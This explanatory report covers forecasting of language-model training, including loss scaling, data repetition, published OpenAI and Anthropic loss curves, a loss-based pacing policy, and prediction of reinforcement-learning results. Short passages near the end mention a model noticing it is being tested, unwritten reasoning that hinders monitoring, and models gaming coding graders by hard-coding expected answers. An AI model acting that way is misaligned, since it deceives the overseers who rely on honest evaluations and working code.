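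Spikes are not always a sign of serious trouble. Microsoft AI saw several early in the MAI-Base-1 run, mostly on computer code and when too many tokens went to a few experts. The loss recovered quickly, and the company finished the run without intervening. Nobody could have been sure from the first few spikes alone which of the two runs would need intervention.

### The GPT-4.5 run

OpenAI encountered another kind of fault, a software bug, while training GPT-4.5. In a video the company published in April 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the run with Alex Paino, Amin Tootoonchian and Daniel Selsam, who had worked on it. The team had been investigating several errors that seemed unrelated, but most of them came from one bug in the function that adds numbers in PyTorch, a widely used software library. The bug occurred rarely and depended on the data.

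A rare software bug is much less likely to appear in a small run than in a large one, even when both use the same software. Suppose a bug occurs once in every 10 million chip-steps, where a chip-step is one chip carrying out one training step. A ladder run with 100 chips and 10,000 steps has about a 10% chance of triggering it. A run with 50,000 chips and 100,000 steps would trigger it about 500 times. Even if the small run failed once, an engineer might blame a faulty chip and restart the run.

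Making training exactly repeatable is a better defense against such departures than adding more small runs. Microsoft AI gives up some training speed so that two runs with the same hardware and settings produce bit-for-bit identical models. After a restart, it compares the losses on repeated steps with the original losses. If an error recurs when engineers replay the same step, they can look for a software bug, and if it doesn't, they can suspect the hardware.

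As far as the team disclosed, the bug did not make OpenAI's forecast fail. Team members said that the scaling laws had held and that GPT-4.5 had met their goal of being about ten times "smarter" than GPT-4, measured in effective compute. They also said they had found during training that some of their changes scaled well and others did not. They did not disclose the predicted or final loss, so their account is weaker evidence than OpenAI's GPT-4 graph.

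GPT-4.5 had a mixed reception. When OpenAI released it in February 2025, Altman warned that it would not "crush benchmarks". On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, OpenAI reported 36.7% for GPT-4.5, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o and 87.3% for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. GPT-4.5 was also expensive to use, and in April OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its developer API. Nobody could have predicted this reception from a loss ladder, because the reception depended partly on price and on what rival models could do.

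### Repeated text

A short run can draw on a data set without ever using the same passage twice, while a long run may have to read it many times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) found that reading the same text up to four times gave almost the same loss as using new text throughout. After that, each further pass was worth noticeably less. They describe this by replacing the number of tokens in the Chinchilla form with an effective number:

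effective tokens = *U* × (1 + *R* × (1 − *e*^(−(*n* − 1)/*R*)))

*U* is the number of unique tokens, *n* is the number of passes over them, and *R* is a constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. The fitted value of *R* is about 15.4, which gives the following results:

| Passes over the text | Worth this many passes' worth of new text | Share of the full value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 93% |
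| 8 | 6.6 | 83% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 66% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 38% |

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) points out that the formula has an upper limit of 1 + *R*, so a model that rereads the text any number of times gains no more than it would from about 16 times as much new text.

Suppose a target run will read a collection of 100 billion tokens eight times. A small run with the same data mix and a hundredth as much training text draws only 8 billion tokens from the collection, all of them new. Forecasts from the small runs therefore overestimate the collection's usefulness in the target run by about 20%.

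A better ladder of small runs can correct most of this error. Microsoft AI shrinks its data sources for the small runs so that the small models repeat text about as often as the large one will. In the example, the developer would keep 1 billion tokens of the collection and train the small model on them eight times. The match is still imperfect because large models memorize more. McKenzie and colleagues cite research in which a model ten times larger memorized roughly 19% more of its training data.

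In its main training phase, MAI-Base-1 trained on its 300 billion tokens of high-quality mathematics about 5.3 times on average, but on only about half of the available web text. Microsoft AI limited every data set to eight passes. In the next phase, it set stricter limits for sources that the model seemed to have memorized. It identified these sources by how much of the recent improvement in loss came from tokens that the model already predicted with at least 99% confidence.

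### Near-duplicates in science text

Counting passes understates repetition if a data set contains many copies of the same material. If every document has four near-copies, a model that goes through the data set eight times reads much the same text 40 times. By the formula above, those 40 readings are worth only about 15.

In a model generation before MAI-Base-1, the ranking of two data mixes reversed between Microsoft AI's small and large models. One mix was about half computer code, and the other had much more science, technology and engineering text. In the smaller models, the science-heavy mix had the lower loss on held-out science text, as the company expected. Microsoft AI then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mix, for about 20 trillion tokens. The science-heavy mix was ahead early on, but the curves crossed about halfway through, and the code-heavy mix finished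 with the lower loss even on science. The company suspects that near-duplicates made the small-model ranking wrong.

When the company examined the losses on individual sources, it found two science collections with more near-duplicates and less variety than the rest. They made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mix and 0.3% of the other. The company hypothesizes that the smaller models learned a lot from these collections but a larger one could learn less from them.

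The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the mixes differed in many other ways. The extra code might have helped the larger model with science. A cleaner test would remove the near-duplicates from the two collections and train on the science-heavy mix again. If the duplicates were the cause, that mix should then stay ahead.

An ordinary ladder of small runs would have been unlikely to reveal the reversal, because even a 23-billion-parameter model trained for a quarter as long would probably have favored the losing mix. Small runs would have been more likely to reveal it if the data sources had been reduced so that near-copies came up as often as in the full run. Checking the data directly takes even less compute than those runs. Microsoft AI now removes exact copies, near-copies, pages built from the same template and documents with very similar meaning, first within each source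 and then across all sources.

For MAI-Base-1, the company also retrained its most promising mixes with about 2.8 times as much compute as in its main search, and the best mix still ranked first. That is reassuring, but the extrapolation is short. Meta's gains from annealing an 8-billion-parameter model had vanished at 405 billion parameters, and a check at 2.8 times the compute might well have missed such a change.

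## Do forecasts hold when the training recipe changes from one generation to the next?

A scaling law describes one recipe, so a developer can predict a particular run by training a ladder with that run's recipe. Predicting how good its models will be in two years requires guessing at recipes that nobody has invented yet. Based on losses that OpenAI published in November 2026, a forecaster who had extended the company's 2022–2025 trend would have put the loss of its latest released model about 13% too high. By contrast, Marin's forecast for its largest Delphi model, from a ladder trained with that model's recipe, missed by less than 0.2%.

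### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's base models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on held-out internal code as in OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast. The table gives some of these losses. The rounded figures for the two oldest models come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the rest come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on Anthropic's reply.

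| Model | Loss of its base model |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 |
| o3 | 0.902 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 |

GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and GPT-6.2 Astra gives it about 47%.

Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two joined straight lines to loss against release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the fit, so the break does not depend on it. The size of the acceleration is less certain than its existence, since METR's estimate ranges from about four to ten times depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till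 glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

In the nine months after the break, loss would have fallen by another 0.017 on the earlier line, but it fell by 0.117 on the later one. The difference of 0.10 is about 13% of GPT-6.2 Astra's loss.

### What a scaling law would have predicted

Standard scaling laws give no reason to expect an acceleration. In the one-variable law, *L* = *aC*^*b* + *c*, the speed at which loss falls over time is

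yearly fall in loss = |*b*| × (*L* − *c*) × yearly growth in ln *C*

If compute grows by the same factor every year, the last term is constant. The middle term shrinks as loss approaches the irreducible loss, so loss falls by less each year. For loss to fall seven times as fast under the same law, the logarithm of compute would have to grow more than seven times as fast. A developer that had been tripling its compute every year would have to multiply it by more than 2,400 every year instead.

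Nobody can buy chips that quickly, so either the recipe improved, the earlier models fell short of what OpenAI's compute allowed, or the measurements are misleading.

A better recipe can shift the loss curve, so that every run needs, say, half as much compute to reach a given loss. It can also make the curve steeper, if the improvement helps more in larger runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOPs and a factor of 4 at 10^25. If the advantage grows steadily between those points, it is proportional to *C*^0.11, and a loss exponent of −0.18 becomes −0.20. A developer that tried the design only at 10^20 FLOPs might not think it worth adopting.

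In either case, a law fitted to the old recipe could accurately predict every run that used that recipe and still not help predict the next generation. OpenAI could have forecast each of these 13 losses accurately from a new ladder of small runs, but the released figures don't show whether it did.

### How much of the improvement came from the recipe?

Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4 gives a rough way to convert OpenAI's losses into compute. GPT-4.5's team said it had about ten times GPT-4's effective compute, meaning that the older recipe would have needed about ten times as much compute to do as well. Over that tenfold increase, loss fell 3.7%, from 0.91 to 0.876. If a plain power law continued at that rate, GPT-6.2 Astra would have about 5,000 times GPT-4.5's effective compute. Adding an irreducible loss to the law would make that figure larger.

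However, a small measurement error would change this result greatly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for a new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If it doesn't, and the new tokens are on average 3% longer, each token holds slightly more text to predict, and GPT-4's loss on the new scale would be about 0.937. The fall from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would then be 6.5%, and the 5,000 figure would drop to about 120.

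In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates, which would show how much of the fall came from using more compute. OpenAI could also train a few small models with each of its 2024 and 2026 recipes and publish both curves. Parallel lines would mean that the new recipe had shifted the curve, and lines that spread apart would mean that it had made the curve steeper.

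According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train, and many took far less. These include models that were the most capable available when they came out. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, from early 2025, took more than 4 × 10^26 FLOPs. Anthropic says better algorithms have improved its models more than bigger runs have, so training compute is now a much poorer guide to a model's ability than loss is. This is a problem for laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which use 10^26 FLOPs to decide which models count as frontier models.

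### Why did the trend break in 2026?

In *gw's Shortform*, on the LessWrong forum, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing for about two years to scale up pretraining and then solving the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, known internally as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition. OpenAI would also have had spare compute for larger runs, and gw estimates that five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for a large run of three to four months. Although gw criticizes METR for omitting this explanation, the post presents it as the leading explanation, not an established one.

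OpenAI's figures fit this account quite well. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The slow years make the later slope look unusually steep. Loss fell by an average of 0.057 a year over the roughly four years from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, a rate between the two that METR found.

Another explanation is that AI has begun to speed up the research. 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), a Chinese article on Pachocki's post, reports that OpenAI researchers credit conversations with Codex, the company's coding agent, for important ideas in GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining. OpenAI also found that in October its agents could complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. The break had already happened by March, and the lower figure for that month suggests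 that agents had only a limited part in it. They could account for more of the progress since.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts for 2027. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, its loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone. If agents are finding the improvements, the loss should keep falling as fast or faster. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027.

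The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph may be an artifact of measurement, partly because newer models train on more code, which helps them on a test made of code. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out collection is small. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured open models on code, web text and a mix of other material, and found that the three sets of losses were strongly correlated. This is some evidence against the concern about code for open models in general, but only OpenAI can check its own models on ordinary prose.

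### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's losses too. 机器之心 lists these values, which come from a different test collection and cannot be compared with OpenAI's:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
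| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased models | August, September and November 2026 | 0.238, 0.231, 0.225 |

Loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and at most about one and a half times as fast from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. If the second period ends with the November internal model instead of Fable 5.2, the rate is 0.043 a year, about twice the earlier rate. METR left OpenAI's internal model out of its fit. If we leave out the internal Claude model too, the acceleration is only modest.

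METR reached a similar view in an update to its post. According to Techkoll, METR concluded that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept improving before then while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This supports the idea that OpenAI was catching up. If a general change in how AI research is done had caused the whole break, Anthropic's curve should have bent more sharply too.

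The internal models also show why plotting loss against release dates can mislead. Anthropic had a model with a loss of 0.238 in August, before it released Fable 5.2, which has about the same loss. If a company waits longer to release some models than others, its progress can appear to speed up or slow down even when the pace of its research hasn't changed.

### The same loss with different abilities

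*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. The post also contains the clearest evidence that such a forecast does not carry over from one generation to the next. Anthropic compared losses with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

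| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 (OpenAI's code) | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 (Anthropic's text) | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Internal Claude model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same pretraining loss, but their scores span 22 points. Most of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers, whose effect pretraining loss does not measure. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores below both o1 and o3. Similarly, among recent Claude models, the August internal model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score.

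Ability and loss also began improving faster at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that is still updated, nostalgebraist (2024) observes that OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Neither date matches February 2026, when METR's own capability index also shows no break.

Techkoll summarizes an explanation for the figures that three METR researchers proposed on December 5. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning. Both capability indexes let a model write as much as it needs. A company can therefore raise its scores for a while by improving how its models use long answers, then make most of its progress in pretraining, and the scores may rise steadily throughout. METR describes this as a hypothesis in an unfinished research note.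 The note does not rule out another explanation, that an index responds too weakly to recent gains.

### Can a loss level predict a new ability?

Pachocki nevertheless ties particular abilities to particular losses. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI's models gained transformative abilities in mathematics and computer security once loss fell below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and they began solving them one after another when loss reached about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between about 0.70 and 0.68.

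This is better evidence than a single success would be, because OpenAI spent a year trying and failing at the same kind of task as its models improved. But reinforcement learning also improved that year, and OpenAI chose 0.76 after seeing the results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The loss threshold that Du and colleagues found for exam scores held across model sizes, but only among models trained on the same text.

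OpenAI could test the claim by giving the same later training to base models with losses of, for example, 0.80, 0.76 and 0.73. If only the models at 0.76 and 0.73 solved open problems, and a smaller model with a loss of 0.76 did as well as a larger one with the same loss, loss would look like the cause. If a new method of reinforcement learning let the 0.80 model solve them too, 0.76 would just be the loss OpenAI's models had reached when the other requirements were met.

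Another company's models would provide an independent check. Anthropic's Claude worked with the mathematician Levent Alpöge on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, so it has reached the level of ability that Pachocki describes, but its loss on OpenAI's code is unknown. If both companies measured their models' loss on the same text, they could see whether the breakthroughs came at similar losses.

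The forecast for 0.68–0.70 is harder to test because nobody knows which abilities to look for, and almost any impressive result could count as a success. OpenAI would need to name the tasks and the passing scores before it trains the model, and it may not have long. At the rate METR found after the break, a developer with a loss of 0.732 would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the earlier rate, it would take about 17 and 28 months.

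### How fast do models improve at a fixed loss?

Ivanov estimated how much open models improve for reasons that loss does not capture. The data cover 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model on text written after all of the models had finished learning, adjusted it for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a linear formula:

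ECI score = constant + *p* × loss + *q* × release date

Here *q*, the yearly gain among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so scores at a fixed loss improved 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, and the result was similar whether loss was measured on code or web text.

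Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models, and judging by Anthropic's figures, it may be too low for them. Eight months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.5 points higher with almost the same loss, a rate of about 16 points a year. OpenAI gained 22 points in about eleven months between GPT-4o and o3. Both companies introduced reasoning models in those months, so the pace may have been unusual. Anthropic's version of the index also may not match Epoch's exactly.

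### Using loss to limit development

Pachocki published the losses to support a proposed policy. Developers would agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and would not train models beyond a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Loss is useful for this purpose because it reflects a broad range of abilities, doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and may signal abilities that no test covers. Developers can also measure it before starting reinforcement learning, which may bring risks of its own.

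*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges: companies' losses are hard to compare, loss isn't tied to any specific danger, it doesn't reflect progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. The last is the irreducible loss problem again, since without a reliable value for that loss, a regulator could not tell whether a limit of 0.70 left much room for improvement or little. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve the comparison problem fairly easily by building a shared test set.

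Kaplan raises three objections, which 机器之心 sets out in detail. One follows from the scores above: a limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Another is that developers could easily make their losses look worse and still end up with an equally good product after reinforcement learning. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or train partly for something other than predicting the next token. Customers don't pay for a low loss, but making a model look worse on a capability index would require selling a worse model or lying about the results.

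Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of how loss can misrepresent a model's ability. A model that never writes the letter Z assigns a probability of zero to any token containing it. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the model's loss is infinite on any text with such a token, although it could be very capable in every other respect. An auditor would catch that trick immediately, but might struggle to tell whether an unusual tokenizer or training objective was a trick.

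Kaplan also objects that limiting only pretraining would push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning on weaker base models, which may be less safe. Anthropic measured misaligned behavior in four models that had gone through the same later training, with lower scores being better. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, so the stronger base models behaved better. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to detect that it was being tested, which could have improved its score. Stronger base models can also do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

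If Ivanov's estimate held for the leading companies, a strict limit on loss could at best cut the speed of progress roughly in half. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome such a limit, and they see the gaps as reasons to add further limits. They worry most that researchers would keep discovering better pretraining methods while the limit prevented anyone from using them. A company that later broke the limit, or waited for it to be lifted, could then apply all those methods in one run. If gw is right about why OpenAI's loss fell so quickly in 2026, something similar has already happened once without any limit.

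## Can the reinforcement learning stage be forecast too?

The reinforcement learning stage can be forecast only in part so far. Researchers have predicted the second half of a run from its first half, but most predictions made before a run starts come from studies of small models that play chess or video games. No developer has published a forecast of a frontier model's score after this stage and then checked it against the result.

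Forecasting the reinforcement learning stage matters because much of released models' benchmark performance comes from it. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same pretraining loss but are 22 points apart on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 14.3% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning on math problems raised its score to 33.1%, and adding 5,000 coding problems to the training set raised it to 46.2%, but a pretraining forecast would have been the same in all three cases.

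### How the stage works

The model attempts a problem many times, and a grader scores each attempt. Training then makes attempts that scored above the problem's average more likely and the others less likely. The grader may be another model, or a program that checks the final answer or runs tests on code. For MAI-Thinking-1, the reasoning model built on MAI-Base-1, Microsoft AI used up to 128 attempts per problem. It kept only problems that the model solved between 10% and 80% of the time, because a model learns little from a problem when nearly every attempt gets the same score.

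Developers use much more compute for reinforcement learning than they used to. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, this training took 100,000 GPU-hours, equal to 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute, and OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1. These figures come from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of whether its results can be forecast.

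### Predicting a run from its first half

Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the pass rate before the stage begins, and *C* is the compute spent on it. *A* is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and the exponent *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

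In the main test, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 math problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. Every 100 steps, they measured its pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection. They fitted the curve to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, then compared it with the rest of the run. This fit gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and a fit to the whole run gave 65.5%. Three shorter runs with the same recipe had ceilings that varied by up to 1.5 points, so the one-point difference is within the variation between runs. A graph in the paper shows the later pass rates close to the predicted curve, but the paper does not give the error as a number.

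The forecast was easier than the size of the run suggests. According to the published constants (*C*_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours, *B* = 1.70), the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. That left at most about 3 percentage points of improvement to predict, so guessing that the model would stop improving would also have come close. In a second test, the researchers fitted the curve for Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, up to 16,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated to 45,000, which left at most about 6 points to predict.

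However, the predicted ceiling depended on the choice of formula. A power law fitted to the same first half of the main run gave a ceiling of 100%, or 74% when the results before 5,000 GPU-hours were left out. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5% with or without those early results.

Unlike a pretraining ladder, this method predicts the end of a run from the early part of the same run. It extrapolates over a factor of only two or three in compute, and the constants apply to one model and one set of problems. A developer must therefore complete a third to a half of the run before getting a forecast. The forecast can help the developer decide whether to continue, but it comes too late to estimate the model's performance when planning the project.

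*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) extrapolates the model's parameters instead of its score. The parameters move in nearly a straight line during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and extending the line from roughly the first 15% of the steps produced models that performed as well as fully trained ones. If this works for large models, a developer could test the extrapolated model rather than forecast the fully trained model's score.

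### What changes the ceiling and what changes the speed

Khatri and colleagues wanted the curves mainly to compare recipes. Some changes raised the ceiling, and others only helped the model approach it faster. The table shows changes that raised the fitted ceiling.

| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | 52% | 61% |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 61% | 64.5% |
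| Up to 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 | 61% | 64.5% |
| Scout instead of the 8-billion-parameter model | 61% | 71% |

The formula that turns scores into changes to the model also affected the ceiling. Penalizing long answers, rescaling the scores and changing how training averages over attempts mostly affected speed.

These effects depend on the rest of the recipe. The researchers combined their best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time. Most of these versions had about the same ceiling. More precise arithmetic, which had added 9 points earlier, now made little difference for the smaller model, though it still helped Scout.

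A short test can also lead developers to choose the wrong recipe. The published constants imply that after 8,000 GPU-hours, the run with the 14,000-token limit had made 90% of its eventual gain, while the run with the 32,000-token limit had made only 34%. A developer who compared their scores at that point would have chosen the shorter limit, which has the lower ceiling.

The curve cannot predict a collapse. The researchers' original recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of the model's answers were hitting the length limit. The accurate forecasts were for stable recipes, and the team learned which ones were stable by running them. Watching the scores may not give enough warning either, because Microsoft AI found that some instabilities were already present in the parameters many steps before performance dropped. Going back to a slightly earlier checkpoint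 therefore often didn't help.

### Forecasting before the stage begins

A developer planning a model would like to predict its final score from its size, its pretraining and the compute set aside for reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tried this with small models that learned chess from records of human games and then practiced on chess puzzles. Their formula is

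score = *f*(*L*) + *g*(*N*, *T*) × log₁₀(*C*/*C*_ref)

Here *L* is the pretraining loss, *N* is the number of parameters, *T* is the number of pretraining tokens and *C* is the reinforcement learning compute. The first term is the score at the reference compute *C*_ref, and it rises as the loss falls. The second term adds a fixed number of points for every tenfold increase in *C*, and that number depends mostly on *T*. The researchers used a straight line because most of their runs were too short to show where the scores would level off.

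They fitted the formula to 36 runs at four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, and tested it in several ways.

| Test | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| Leave out one run, use its measured pretraining loss | 1.0 |
| Leave out one run, predict its loss too | 1.9 |
| Two new sizes within the fitted range, predict the loss too | 2.3 |
| Leave out the largest size, predict the loss too | 4.8 |

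The last test most resembles a real forecast, and it had the largest error even though the largest model was only 3.4 times the size of the next one. The formula also predicted how high a run's scores would be better than it predicted how they would change. For a typical left-out run in the second test, a flat line at the run's true average would have fitted better than the predicted curve. Shen and colleagues point out that some runs hardly improved, which makes this a harsh comparison.

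Chess is much simpler than language, and these models used a vocabulary of only 81 tokens. The researchers also trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from different stages of its pretraining. The checkpoints with lower loss again did better afterwards. This result supports the general pattern but doesn't test a forecast for a larger model. The formula also assumes one pretraining recipe, and models from different developers can differ widely in ability at the same loss.

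In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built something closer to a true ladder, using agents that play two video games. They extrapolated to runs with up to 100 times as much compute. The average game score did not extrapolate well, because the points a game awards don't track learning smoothly. So they compared every pair of agents on the same set of levels and converted the win rates into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. In the game Craftax, the rating rose by about 224 points for every tenfold increase in compute. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with ten times as much compute as another would do better on about 78% of the levels.

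This is a soft metric for reinforcement learning, with the usual drawback that a rating still has to be converted into the score people want. Zheng and colleagues also found that the best model size in Craftax did not always grow with compute, and they argue that some environments may have no scaling law.

A simpler predictor is how often the base model solves a problem at least once in several attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that models that did better on this measure generally did better after reinforcement learning. This makes sense because training can reinforce a correct solution only if the model sometimes finds one. Accuracy on a single attempt can be misleading. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), a paper on training robots, cites research in which models with higher scores before reinforcement learning had lower scores after it.

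### Tests that differ from the training problems

The validation problems in Khatri and colleagues' main forecast came from the same collection as the training problems. Performance on those problems can diverge from performance on the other tasks users care about. In the same study, runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their validation scores were still rising.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Tan et al., 2026) reports a predictable power law for models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues note that Tan et al. also checked their extrapolations only on problems like those used in training. Cheng and colleagues tested their own forecasts on outside benchmarks. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued the runs to step 350, by which point they had used nearly twice as much compute as at step 200.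 The forecasts were reliable for math benchmarks and the average score, but less reliable for coding and planning.

The researchers compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The two often looked almost identical over the first 200 steps, so the early results could not show which would predict better. After that, the run trained only on math stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that included code leveled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. The curve's fitted ceiling also depended on how compute was measured. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the ceiling for the run that included code was 48.5% with compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% with compute in training steps. The model had already reached 36.7%.

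A forecast of math scores would not have predicted how training on math changed the models' other abilities. The Qwen model's score on a test of following instructions fell from 66.2% to 59.6%, and its score on a safety test of refusing harmful requests fell from 74.0% to 66.3%. On a test of using software tools, training on the same math problems lowered Qwen's score by 8 points but raised the score of Google's Gemma 3 by 9.

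A forecast can also mislead if the model learns to exploit the grader. Suppose a coding problem comes with ten tests, and the model learns to write programs that return the ten expected answers without solving the problem. A forecast of its rising pass rate could be accurate even though the programs are useless. Held-out problems don't reveal this if they use the same kind of grader. Microsoft AI sometimes retrains a base model on successful attempts from earlier in the process, and at that point it can filter out attempts that exploit the grader, but only the ones its filters detect.

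### What developers have published about their own models

Microsoft AI reports that MAI-Thinking-1's scores rose steadily with the logarithm of training over thousands of steps. However, its graph of math and coding scores joins several runs, some of which collapsed, and the company switched to newer base models along the way. It also raised the limit on the model's output in stages from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, which Khatri and colleagues' results suggest would raise the ceiling. A curve fitted to the first stage could therefore have been accurate for that stage but forecast too low a final score. Microsoft AI also trained three specialist models, combined them into one and gave that model a last round of reinforcement learning, so no single curve covers all the training behind the released model.

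Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) calls its gains from reinforcement learning "smooth, predictable". It shows accuracy rising with the number of steps on both the training data and held-out tasks. These results come from a finished run, and Meta reports no earlier prediction or forecast error.

Outsiders have little to work from besides the benchmark scores that developers publish. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published results to compare the gains from more reinforcement learning with the gains from giving a reasoning model more compute when it answers. He estimates that it typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times more compute at answer time. If that is right, the first reasoning models could improve rapidly because developers had started with very little reinforcement learning compute, and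 further gains of that kind will soon become impractically expensive. The estimate describes a general trend and cannot be used to predict the next model's score.

Developers could test their own forecasts with almost no extra work, because they already record scores throughout each run. They would only need to fit a curve partway through, save a dated prediction and publish the error when the run ends.
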